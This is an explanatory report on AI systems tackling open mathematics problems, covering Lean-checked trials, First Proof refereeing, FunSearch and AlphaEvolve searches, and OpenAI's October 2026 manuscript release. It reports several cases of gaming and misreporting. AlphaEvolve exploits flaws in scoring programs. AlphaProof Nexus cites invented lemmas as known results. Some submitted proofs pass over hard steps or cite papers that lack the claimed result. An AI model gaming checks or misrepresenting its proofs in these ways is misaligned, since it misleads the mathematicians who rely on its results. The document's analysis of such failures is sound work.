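The design of a simple loop still matters, though. On 100 university competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple loop but better in h1 at the same budget, because h1 let it use tools and stored context more efficiently. Which model does better can therefore depend on the loop, and loops that use different models are hard to compare.

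### Misstated problems

AlphaProof Nexus and h1 can succeed by either proving or disproving a statement, so a mistranslation that makes the statement false can give them an easy success. For example, h1 disproved the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, because the formal version was missing a hypothesis. Moalla and colleagues found several mistranslated statements in Formal Conjectures through short disproofs, and the maintainers have since fixed most of them.

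An ambiguous word is harder to catch. Erdős problems 125 and 741 originally referred only to "density". If the share of numbers up to *N* that belong to a set approaches a limit as *N* grows, that limit is the set's natural density. If the share keeps fluctuating, mathematicians can use the lower density, the smallest value that it keeps approaching, or the upper density, the largest such value. The agent settled the first formal versions, which used natural density. People then changed the wording to lower density in 125 and upper density in one part of 741, and the agent settled those versions too. The answer to that part of 741 depends on the type of density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the agent disproved the natural-density version and proved the upper-density one, while the lower-density version is still open.

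A formal statement can also be easier than the intended problem. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two collections of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, which people stated in Lean and the agent proved correct. The kernel had correctly verified the first proof, but only Green could say that it didn't settle his problem.

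### The same 492 conjectures, tried twice

DeepMind's second large trial of AlphaProof Nexus started from 2,649 open conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini selected 500 as non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for a prover, and translated them into Lean. A Lean upgrade made eight unusable, leaving 492.

The agent first had to prove that each formal definition gives the correct first few terms of the sequence, to guard against mistranslation. It then proved 44 of the conjectures (9%) that people judged correctly translated and previously unproved.

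Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same 492 formal statements to newer models in a minimal loop with a command line, a text editor and a budget display. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $10 per settled conjecture, roughly the same as AlphaProof Nexus.

The yields of 9% and 30% have the same denominator because the statements are identical. The comparison still mixes the effects of the loop and the model, because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus. DeepMind's team also had people review its 44 results, whereas Adamczewski didn't recheck the translations. Mistranslated conjectures are probably easier to settle, so some of the 147 may not be real solutions. A second checking program, Comparator, rejected the solutions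 to five conjectures whose formal statements had a defect and accepted two that SafeVerify had run out of resources to check, which lowered the total to 144.

The share of conjectures settled rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of 100 randomly chosen conjectures, with a limit of $200 per conjecture. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent made a difference.

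Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. One of Sun's conjectures is that every positive whole number can be written as a sum of four squares, *x*² + *y*² + *z*² + *w*², where *z* is positive and *yz*(5*x*² + 7*y*² + 9*z*²) is itself a square. Sun also conjectured that the only numbers with exactly one such representation are 1, 7, 23, 647 and 863, and these multiplied by powers of 4. A disproof costing $39 showed that 69,383 also has exactly one, 187² + 147² + 6² + 113². Since 69,383 is odd and not one of the five, the conjecture is false. A search found this representation, and a Lean-checked count of all the other ways to write 69,383 as four squares proved that none of them meets the conditions.

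### Problems chosen to be hard

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting among 652 problems still open on the website. Each would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 settled none.

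GPT-5.5 had settled 26% of the OEIS conjectures, and Claude Fable 5 had settled 44 of 100, so the choice of problems can change a model's yield from a large fraction to zero. The trials with Lean as verifier gave these yields:

| System | Statements | Settled | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős statements, all those in Formal Conjectures | 9 | 2.5% |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 236 open targets from Formal Conjectures | 8 | 3.4% |
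| GPT-6 Astra | 68 Erdős conjectures that Bloom chose | 2 | 2.9% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 OEIS conjectures | 44 | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the same 492 OEIS conjectures | 147 | 29.9% |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The first three yields are similar, but they come from different selections of problems. The same caution applies to OpenAI's October 2026 run on about 4,000 problems.

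Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, raised its total from two conjectures to five:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The chance of success differs enormously between problems, as it did for the competition problems that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. In total, these attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per settled conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the original run.

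Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some constant fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fixed fraction, however small, there is an *n* for which the largest number can be below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof does not show how large *n* must be, though Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would probably show this.

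Lean's limits also affect these yields. A model may have a correct argument and still fail because the argument needs standard results that Mathlib lacks. The model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, though mathematicians would often accept that as a resolution.

### Proofs that people have to check

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems without requiring formal proofs. The problems come from the contributors' own research, and the contributors have solved them but not published the answers. In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers released ten questions, posted the encrypted answers, and gave anyone a week to try the questions. *First Proof* (2026) specified no grading scheme and said the list was not yet a benchmark.

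OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten First Proof problems and judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. It had at first believed its proof of problem 2 as well, but changed its mind after the organisers' comments and analysis by other mathematicians. The model did not produce these results autonomously. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies for it to retry, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

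Other entries were even harder to interpret. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that it was sometimes unclear how much the AI had done by itself. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes an article reporting that several entries seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules forbade mathematical help from people.

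The organisers changed the rules for the second round, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*, and again for the third:

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest proof by a contributor | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Who judged the proofs | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees each | Two or three expert referees each |
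| Effect of a wrong proof | No formal grade | Rejection | Possible negative score |

From June, each system also had to solve all ten problems within 24 hours without further help.

In the June round, four systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. A technical fault caused the one missing solution, so no system withheld an answer because of low confidence. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days and wrote at least two reports on each solution. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that was correct apart from minor revisions.

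ProofCouncil, an academic system that makes many calls to commercial models, solved six of the ten problems. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of nine analysed problems at about $12 each, and ProofCouncil cost more. If two experts have to read each answer, their time probably costs more than the $12 query.

The referees often complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed over the hard ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that don't contain the claimed result. Several answers to a problem about paper Möbius bands borrowed phrasing and labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it.

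AlphaProof Nexus behaved similarly. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined its best partial proofs of problems it had failed to solve, and found that it often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the original problem. Telling it not to do so didn't help. It also left lemmas unproved, citing them as known results, but those results were invented. In Lean, every such gap still contains `sorry`, so the checker rejects the proof automatically, whereas referees in the First Proof trials had to find the gaps themselves.

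For the October round, the organisers introduced scores from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result. This discourages systems from submitting proofs they have little confidence in. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results, counting a solution as correct if it scored at least 0.5. ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct.

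ProofCouncil's increase from six to nine doesn't measure progress, because the problems and the scoring both changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds for this reason. First Proof yields also can't be compared with the Erdős yields, since every First Proof problem has a known proof of limited length.

A slower check can leave a trial without any confirmed results. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) had one copy of GPT-5 write a proof and another criticise it until the critic accepted the proof or the loop reached its limit. The prover then had to translate the proof into Lean. A person would compare the formal hypotheses and conclusion with the original theorem, and Lean would check the rest.

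They reported that the protocol solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But a notice at the top of the November 2025 version warns readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, because formalization was taking much longer than expected. "Almost a third" is therefore the share of conjectures whose proofs a second copy of the same model accepted, and the number confirmed by the whole protocol was still unknown.

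Le Duc and Liberti point out that their protocol certifies only the Lean proof. If a person compares only the hypotheses and conclusions of the English and Lean versions, the English proof may still contain an error that the Lean proof avoids.

### Programs that score constructions

Some problems are solved by constructing an object, such as a large set or a dense arrangement of points, and a program can measure each candidate directly. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, applied a language model to such problems. The model writes a short program that builds an object, another program scores the object, and the best programs go into the next prompt as examples to improve on.

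FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For *n* = 2, a cap set cannot contain all of 00, 01 and 02, because their first digits add up to 0 and their second digits add up to 3.

FunSearch's model wrote a function that gives every list a priority, rather than writing out the set itself. A fixed program then went through the lists in priority order and added each one that didn't complete a forbidden triple. Suppose the function puts lists without a 2 first. For *n* = 2, the program adds 00, 01, 10 and 11. It then rejects every other list; 22, for example, would complete a triple with 00 and 11. The score is 4, the best possible.

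The same priority gives 2ⁿ lists for any *n*, because three different lists of 0s and 1s can never add up to zero in every position. For *n* = 8 this is only 256 lists, whereas FunSearch found a cap set of 512. The previous record was 496.

That result is easy to check. Any two lists have exactly one third list that would complete a forbidden triple, so a program only needs to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is absent each time. This proves that the largest cap set has at least 512 lists. The result is therefore a lower bound, though Le Duc and Liberti describe it as an improved upper bound. Finding one set does not rule out a larger one.

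Unlike a proof checker, a score can measure partial progress. A cap set of 500 lists scores higher than one of 490, so a search can improve step by step. A proof checker rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects one with ten, which is why AlphaProof Nexus needed a second model to rate its unfinished proofs.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, extended FunSearch's method to longer programs and more kinds of problem. In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported a trial on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Matching a known result counts as a success in this trial but not in the trials on open Erdős problems, so the success rates are not comparable.

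Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in the scoring programs. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the program tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10π*x*) passes because it is zero at those points, though it is negative everywhere between them. A program that scores cap sets can have a similar flaw. If it tests only triples of different lists but counts repeated lists, a collection of 00 repeated a thousand times scores 1,000.

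Flaws in a scoring program are worse in a long search than in a single test, because the search keeps whichever candidate scores highest, and one that exploits a flaw can score higher than any legitimate one. A program that scores almost every candidate correctly may therefore still score the winner incorrectly. People can fix a flaw once they notice it, but the search may then find another.

Two collections of open problems show how difficult it is to write a good scoring program. HorizonMath includes problems that ask for an exact formula for a number, and accepts a formula if its value agrees with a precise numerical one. A model could pass by writing out the digits, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers. A formula that passes is still only a conjecture, as with the output of the Ramanujan Machine. FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate program for each of its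 50 problems. Its makers removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs did not reliably recognise correct solutions. They also estimate that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. For those problems, a search can run forever without its score ever showing that no such solution exists.

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so no scoring program applies to them. A search for objects can still help find a statement worth proving. In one optimization problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues let the full agent choose an algorithm's step sizes and prove a bound on the algorithm's speed at the same time. The agent found new step sizes with a better bound than earlier work, and the bound holds for a whole class of problems. Experiments with AlphaEvolve also suggested two new variants of a famous conjecture about graphs, and AlphaProof Nexus proved one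 of them.

The conjecture can also come from a much older program. In 1996 Graffiti generated an inequality about the largest number of leaves a spanning tree of a graph can have, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it thirty years later.

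## The release of 722 machine-written manuscripts in October 2026

Most of the trials described so far used public lists of problems. During 2026 OpenAI also published solutions to open problems it had chosen itself: one in May, ten in August and several hundred in October. Mathematicians read the May proof, and Lean checked all ten of the August results. In October Lean had checked the main results of fewer than half of the manuscripts.

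### One result in May, ten in August

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be distance 1 apart when there are *n* points in the plane. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so a large grid has nearly 2*n* pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, each point away from the edge also has eight partners three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². This raises the total to nearly 6*n*. Finer grids can make this multiple of *n* as large as we like, but as *n* increases it grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

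On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* recounts. Hacker News' *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* quotes OpenAI's claim that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many *n*, there is an arrangement with at least *n*^(1 + δ) such pairs. The model's proof gave no value for δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that 0.014 works. The gain is tiny at ordinary sizes, since *n*^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until *n* is about 10⁷¹, but the conjecture was about growth, so any fixed positive δ refutes it.

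According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the construction starts from a grid in a higher-dimensional space, chosen for its symmetries, and flattens it onto the plane. OpenAI relied on human verification, privately asking Sawin, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and other mathematicians to check the proof. Others have since built on it, and one follow-up paper refutes the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which predicted that any set of *n* numbers has nearly *n*² different sums or nearly *n*² different products.

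On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. One was a proof that finite permutations cannot approximate certain infinite groups. Another settled Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates in their interior. In the plane, the largest such shape is the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which has area 4.5. The result gives the largest possible volume in every dimension.

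OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to solve all ten problems at roughly $2,000, at the public prices of its Sol model. That is an average of about $200 per problem. The total probably leaves out two later steps, in which people wrote up the arguments with the model's help and the model translated them into Lean.

It also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. If the model had tried a hundred problems at $200 each and solved ten, each success would have cost $2,000.

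The checking was more thorough than in May in one way and less so in another. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files for the 249-page manuscript contain no `sorry` and concludes that every step is fully verified. That conclusion is reasonable for the proof steps, but it doesn't establish that the mathematics was translated correctly into Lean. According to noze, OpenAI made the translation easier to check by listing the twelve main Lean statements and the axioms each proof uses, so a reader can start with those instead of the full manuscript. The list gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and noze reports that peer review had yet to begin.

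### What OpenAI released on 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in a public repository. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model that the company has not released. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), this is the model behind the company's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations. It is separate from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had made public in early September, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports.

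The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, averaging about 1.9 papers each. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow catalogued part of the release the next day in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists 40 families with 73 papers in theoretical computer science and 37 families with 50 papers in combinatorics.

A few titles from the catalogue give an idea of the range:

- Five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours. Seven are enough, so the answer is now six or seven.
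- A computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers (matrices) in roughly *n*^(9/4) steps. The method taught in school takes about *n*³.
- Borsuk's conjecture fails in nine dimensions. It would have meant that any bounded shape there splits into ten pieces, each with a smaller diameter than the original.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, meaning one copy of the model working through many steps by itself (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

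Constantin lists two exceptions to the usual procedure. The first is a theorem that limits where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, and a person edited its write-up to make it more readable. The other is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. Leech and colleagues suspect that the zeta result took far more than three hours of computing. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much computing the most famous results took.

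### Yield per problem

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a yield of about 9%. The yield per problem could be somewhat higher, because a single family can answer more than one problem. One of Fortnow's families, for example, covers both the Courtade–Kumar conjecture and the Hellinger conjecture.

The success rate is lower if only complete solutions count. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own classification, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, with about 10% in neither group. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

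Seventy-eight of the 372, or 21%, are counterexamples. Leech and colleagues stress that most of the others are general proofs. A computer can sometimes verify a single counterexample directly, but a general proof has to be checked in Lean or by a reader. Some counterexamples also need long proofs, such as the infinite family of arrangements that disproved the unit-distance conjecture.

The table puts the main figures side by side. The counts of full and partial solutions come from rounded percentages.

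| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 | |
| Families of results | 372 | 9% of problems |
| Families fully solved | about 234 | 63% of families, 6% of problems |
| Families with special cases solved | about 100 | 27% of families, 2.5% of problems |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of families |
| Manuscripts on 6 October | 722 | |
| Manuscripts with the main result in Lean | 300 | 42% of the 719 left after withdrawals |
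| Manuscripts withdrawn by 10 October | 3 | 0.4% of 722 |
| Manuscripts repaired by 10 October | 14 | 1.9% of 722 |

Leech and colleagues find the 9% success rate extremely impressive, though they note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The OEIS and Erdős trials showed that comparing such rates is risky unless the problems are equally hard.

The October problems do not seem to have been easy. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 372 on a list of the 500 most important open problems, as judged by AI systems. If OpenAI tried all 500, the yield on them was 18%, about double the overall rate. The list ranks problems by importance and not difficulty, which may be why the yield was not lower than for obscure problems.

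The three-hour figure covers only attempts that produced results, so counting failed attempts raises the cost per family. If each of the 4,000 attempts had taken three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family. At the estimated $100 to $1,000 per three hours, each family would cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The upper end is close to the roughly $10,000 per solved problem in GPT-6 Astra's first run on Bloom's list. Failed attempts may have run much longer than successful ones, in which case even $11,000 is too low.

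### Lean coverage and corrections

Published Lean percentages differ because people have counted different things. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalized out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. Buzzard counted papers that come with some Lean code, which may cover only part of a paper, and got around 45%. Fortnow puts a badge on any family for which the repository has a formalization, even though a family may contain several papers. The 45% in the comparison by Leech and colleagues is the earlier success rate and is unrelated to Lean. OpenAI plans to add formalizations as it obtains them, so the Lean percentages will go out of date.

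The other 58% of the manuscripts got into the release by some other route. OpenAI says the collection is at different stages of verification and warns in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". How many do depends on how often the model submitted a wrong proof instead of giving up, and how often OpenAI's other checks let a wrong proof through. OpenAI's announcement gives neither rate.

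The number of wrong results in the release could vary widely. Suppose the model attempted a proof for every problem and about 3,600 of these proofs were wrong. A filter that let through 1% of the wrong proofs would have put 36 wrong results in the release, about a tenth of the 372, and one that let through 5% would have put in 180, nearly half. If the model usually gave up when it was stuck, there would be far fewer wrong results. But the systems in the June round of First Proof submitted an answer to every problem they could, so we can't assume that a model gives up.

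On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October the company had repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues, who consider this normal in frontier mathematics.

OpenAI acknowledged mistakes in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within four days. This share is a minimum because it includes only the mistakes that somebody had found and OpenAI had acknowledged by then. It could rise for years as specialists work through the papers, since some are very long and few people are qualified to read any given one. OpenAI has promised to keep every earlier version public, so outsiders will be able to count the changes.

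Results formalized in Lean also need human readers. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### A strip without zeros

The most discussed result concerns the Riemann zeta function, the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where *s* can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a value when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and a standard method extends the function to every other *s* except 1 itself. A zero is a value of *s* for which ζ(*s*) = 0. Apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all of them have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all have a real part of exactly 1/2.

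Number theorists care about the zeros because an exact formula links them to the primes. The formula starts with a smooth estimate of the weighted count of primes up to *x* and corrects it with one wave for every zero. A zero with real part *b* adds a wave of height roughly *x*^*b*, so zeros further to the right allow the primes to be distributed more irregularly.

Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region where the real part is close to 1. This region gets narrower as the imaginary part grows, so no strip of fixed width was known to be free of zeros. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip between 0 and 1 are symmetric about 1/2, so none of them has a real part below 1/8 either, and the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

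The new theorem implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the error in the estimate is at most about 10⁷⁰, ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to about 10⁴⁰.

The 199-page paper also covers a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, which give the same information about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, .... The result for these functions rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 for which number theorists have long had to make exceptions in their theorems.

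This result has a Lean proof, and its formal statement is only nine lines long. It uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which OpenAI didn't write. The central claim needs little more than this:

```
theorem zero_free (s : ℂ) (h : 7 / 8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

Here `s.re` is the real part of *s*. Anyone who trusts Mathlib's definition can read such a statement in a minute and rely on the kernel instead of reading the 199 pages. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging in the official statement, and they also point out that someone outside OpenAI replicated the check. Among the October results, this is a nearly ideal case for automatic verification, because the statement is short and concerns an object that was already in the library, while the proof would take specialists a long time to read.

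The check does not measure how original the proof is. Leech and colleagues describe its main contribution as a new sieve (a method of estimating how many numbers remain after certain multiples are removed) that makes two existing methods compatible. They quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who thought the theorem was a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the Riemann hypothesis itself.

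### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that would decide whether any given polynomial equation, with any number of unknowns, has a solution in whole numbers. For example, *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists, but the question remained open for solutions in rational numbers (fractions).

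The natural way to settle the question is to reduce it to the case of integers, which mathematicians already understand. This requires an equation that picks out the integers from among the fractions. Equations can pick out other sets, such as the fractions that are zero or positive, since *x* = *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² has a solution in fractions exactly when the fraction *x* is zero or positive. If some equation did the same for the integers, we could impose it on each unknown in any other equation to force the unknowns to be integers. A method for fractions would then also decide questions about integers, which is impossible, so no method for fractions could exist.

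Nobody has found an equation that picks out the integers. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof does not need one, but it depends on two other new results in the same release. One is about elliptic curves, which are curves with equations like *y*² = *x*³ − 2. The other is a case, at the prime 2, of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, which links certain algebraic objects to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed either result.

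The answer to Hilbert's question therefore depends on three manuscripts being correct. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of containing a fatal error, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all three are sound is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the headline result has about a 14% chance of failing. If Lean proofs covered the two supporting results, and their formal statements were faithful, the risk would fall to the main paper's 5%.

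### How errors spread through a batch

The withdrawals of 7 October are a real example of this problem. According to Retraction Watch, the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that two others used. All three were withdrawn, and reading either of the two dependent papers on its own might not have revealed the error.

Dependence of this kind makes more papers unsound than contain errors of their own. Suppose that 3% of the 722 manuscripts, about 22, contain a fatal error. If half of the manuscripts also rely on one other manuscript in the release, about 10 more will fail only because of an error in the manuscript they rely on. Longer chains would add more. The real share of manuscripts that depend on others isn't known, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

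Mathematicians have always built on each other's results, and published papers contain errors too. But people normally have months or years to read a theorem, lecture on it and try to use it before much else depends on it. In October the supporting results and the results that rely on them appeared on the same day, so nobody had had that chance.

Readers can limit the damage from errors by first checking the manuscripts on which the most others depend and leaving those that no other paper uses for later. OpenAI's Lean proof of the zeta result was especially valuable because four other papers in the release cite that result, so an error in it could have invalidated several papers.

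Lean also shows which results a proof assumes. Someone who formalized the Hilbert paper without its two supporting results would have to mark them with `sorry`, add them as axioms or write them into the theorem statement as hypotheses. The command `#print axioms` reveals the first two, and the third is visible in the statement. In a prose paper, the same dependence may appear only as a single citation.

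When the proof of a supporting result fails, a paper that relies on it may still correctly prove that the main theorem follows if the supporting result is true. Lean can certify this conditional theorem, though it is weaker than the main one. A new proof of the supporting result would then complete the proof of the main theorem.

One model wrote all of the manuscripts, so it could have made the same subtle mistake in several papers that have no references in common. Citations would not reveal the repetition, so when readers find an error, it makes sense to search the rest of the release for the same step.

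### What OpenAI did not publish

Outsiders cannot repeat the October experiment because OpenAI has not released the model, though the company says it is working on a responsible release. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom could test the older GPT-6 Astra on their own list of problems, with their own limits, and report every failure.

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Without the other prompts, readers can't tell how much help the model received. Solving a problem from its statement alone is a very different test from solving it with a suggested strategy or a list of the most relevant papers. OpenAI's account of its First Proof entry in February shows that its staff sometimes suggested strategies. The phrase "a single prompt to a single agent" also doesn't specify how many times OpenAI ran each problem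 before a run succeeded. Mathematicians on an independent advisory group had asked for this kind of information a week before the release.

The largest gap is the failures. OpenAI chose to release nothing for more than 3,600 problems, and readers cannot work out from the total alone the model's yield in algebra, for example, or on famous problems compared with obscure ones. They also cannot tell whether the failures were near misses, dead ends or wrong proofs that OpenAI's checks caught. In a comment on the August results, quoted by thezvi, Sichu Lu hoped that OpenAI was keeping a record of everything that went wrong, since it was probably worth more to the future of mathematics than the successes.

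The missing information does not affect the truth of a theorem with a Lean proof and a faithful statement. Anyone can download the file and check the proof with the Lean kernel, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof, how many attempts it took or what the prompt contained. The missing information does matter for claims about the generator's yield, its cost, how independently it worked and how likely it is to solve a new problem.

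## Audits of what a successful check establishes

OpenAI's October release included Lean code for nearly 300 papers, which anyone can download. On 12 November Kevin Buzzard explained on Xena what a reader has to do before concluding from such code that a paper is correct. Buzzard asks four questions, which matter most when a model wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
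2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated, from the standard axioms alone?
4. Does the proof depend on a fault in the kernel?

For many of the October papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any failures. Programs can do most of the work on compilation, axioms and the kernel, but a person has to read the statements to check that they match.

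### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

The test compares the main theorem in the paper with the main theorem in the code. Buzzard counts 290 October papers with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 250, or 35% of the 719 manuscripts, fewer than the 300 formalized main results OpenAI reports. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete, and included whatever it had.

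One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement, but it isn't the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also doesn't prove the result the paper claims. Someone who knew only that these papers "come with Lean code" could wrongly assume that the kernel had checked the claimed theorems.

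A mismatch like this is easy to see once somebody looks. It is harder to spot when the theorem reads correctly and the mistake is in a definition. Take perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their divisors other than themselves, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd one exists. Suppose a model writes:

```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

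theorem no_odd_perfect (n : ℕ) (h1 : 1 < n) (h : IsPerfect n) : Even n
```

The theorem looks right but is misstated, because Mathlib's `divisors` includes the number itself. For any *n* above 1, both 1 and *n* are divisors, so the sum is at least *n* + 1. No number above 1 is therefore "perfect" under this definition, and the theorem is vacuously true. The kernel would accept a very short proof, but that proof would not help answer the old question. A proof of the same theorem with `properDivisors` in place of `divisors` would settle it.

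Testing the definition on known cases can catch such mistakes. Here, the test would reveal the mistake because nobody could prove that 6 is perfect. AlphaProof Nexus had to pass a test of this kind on integer sequences before it could try a conjecture. But a definition can agree with the intended one on every tested case and still differ elsewhere.

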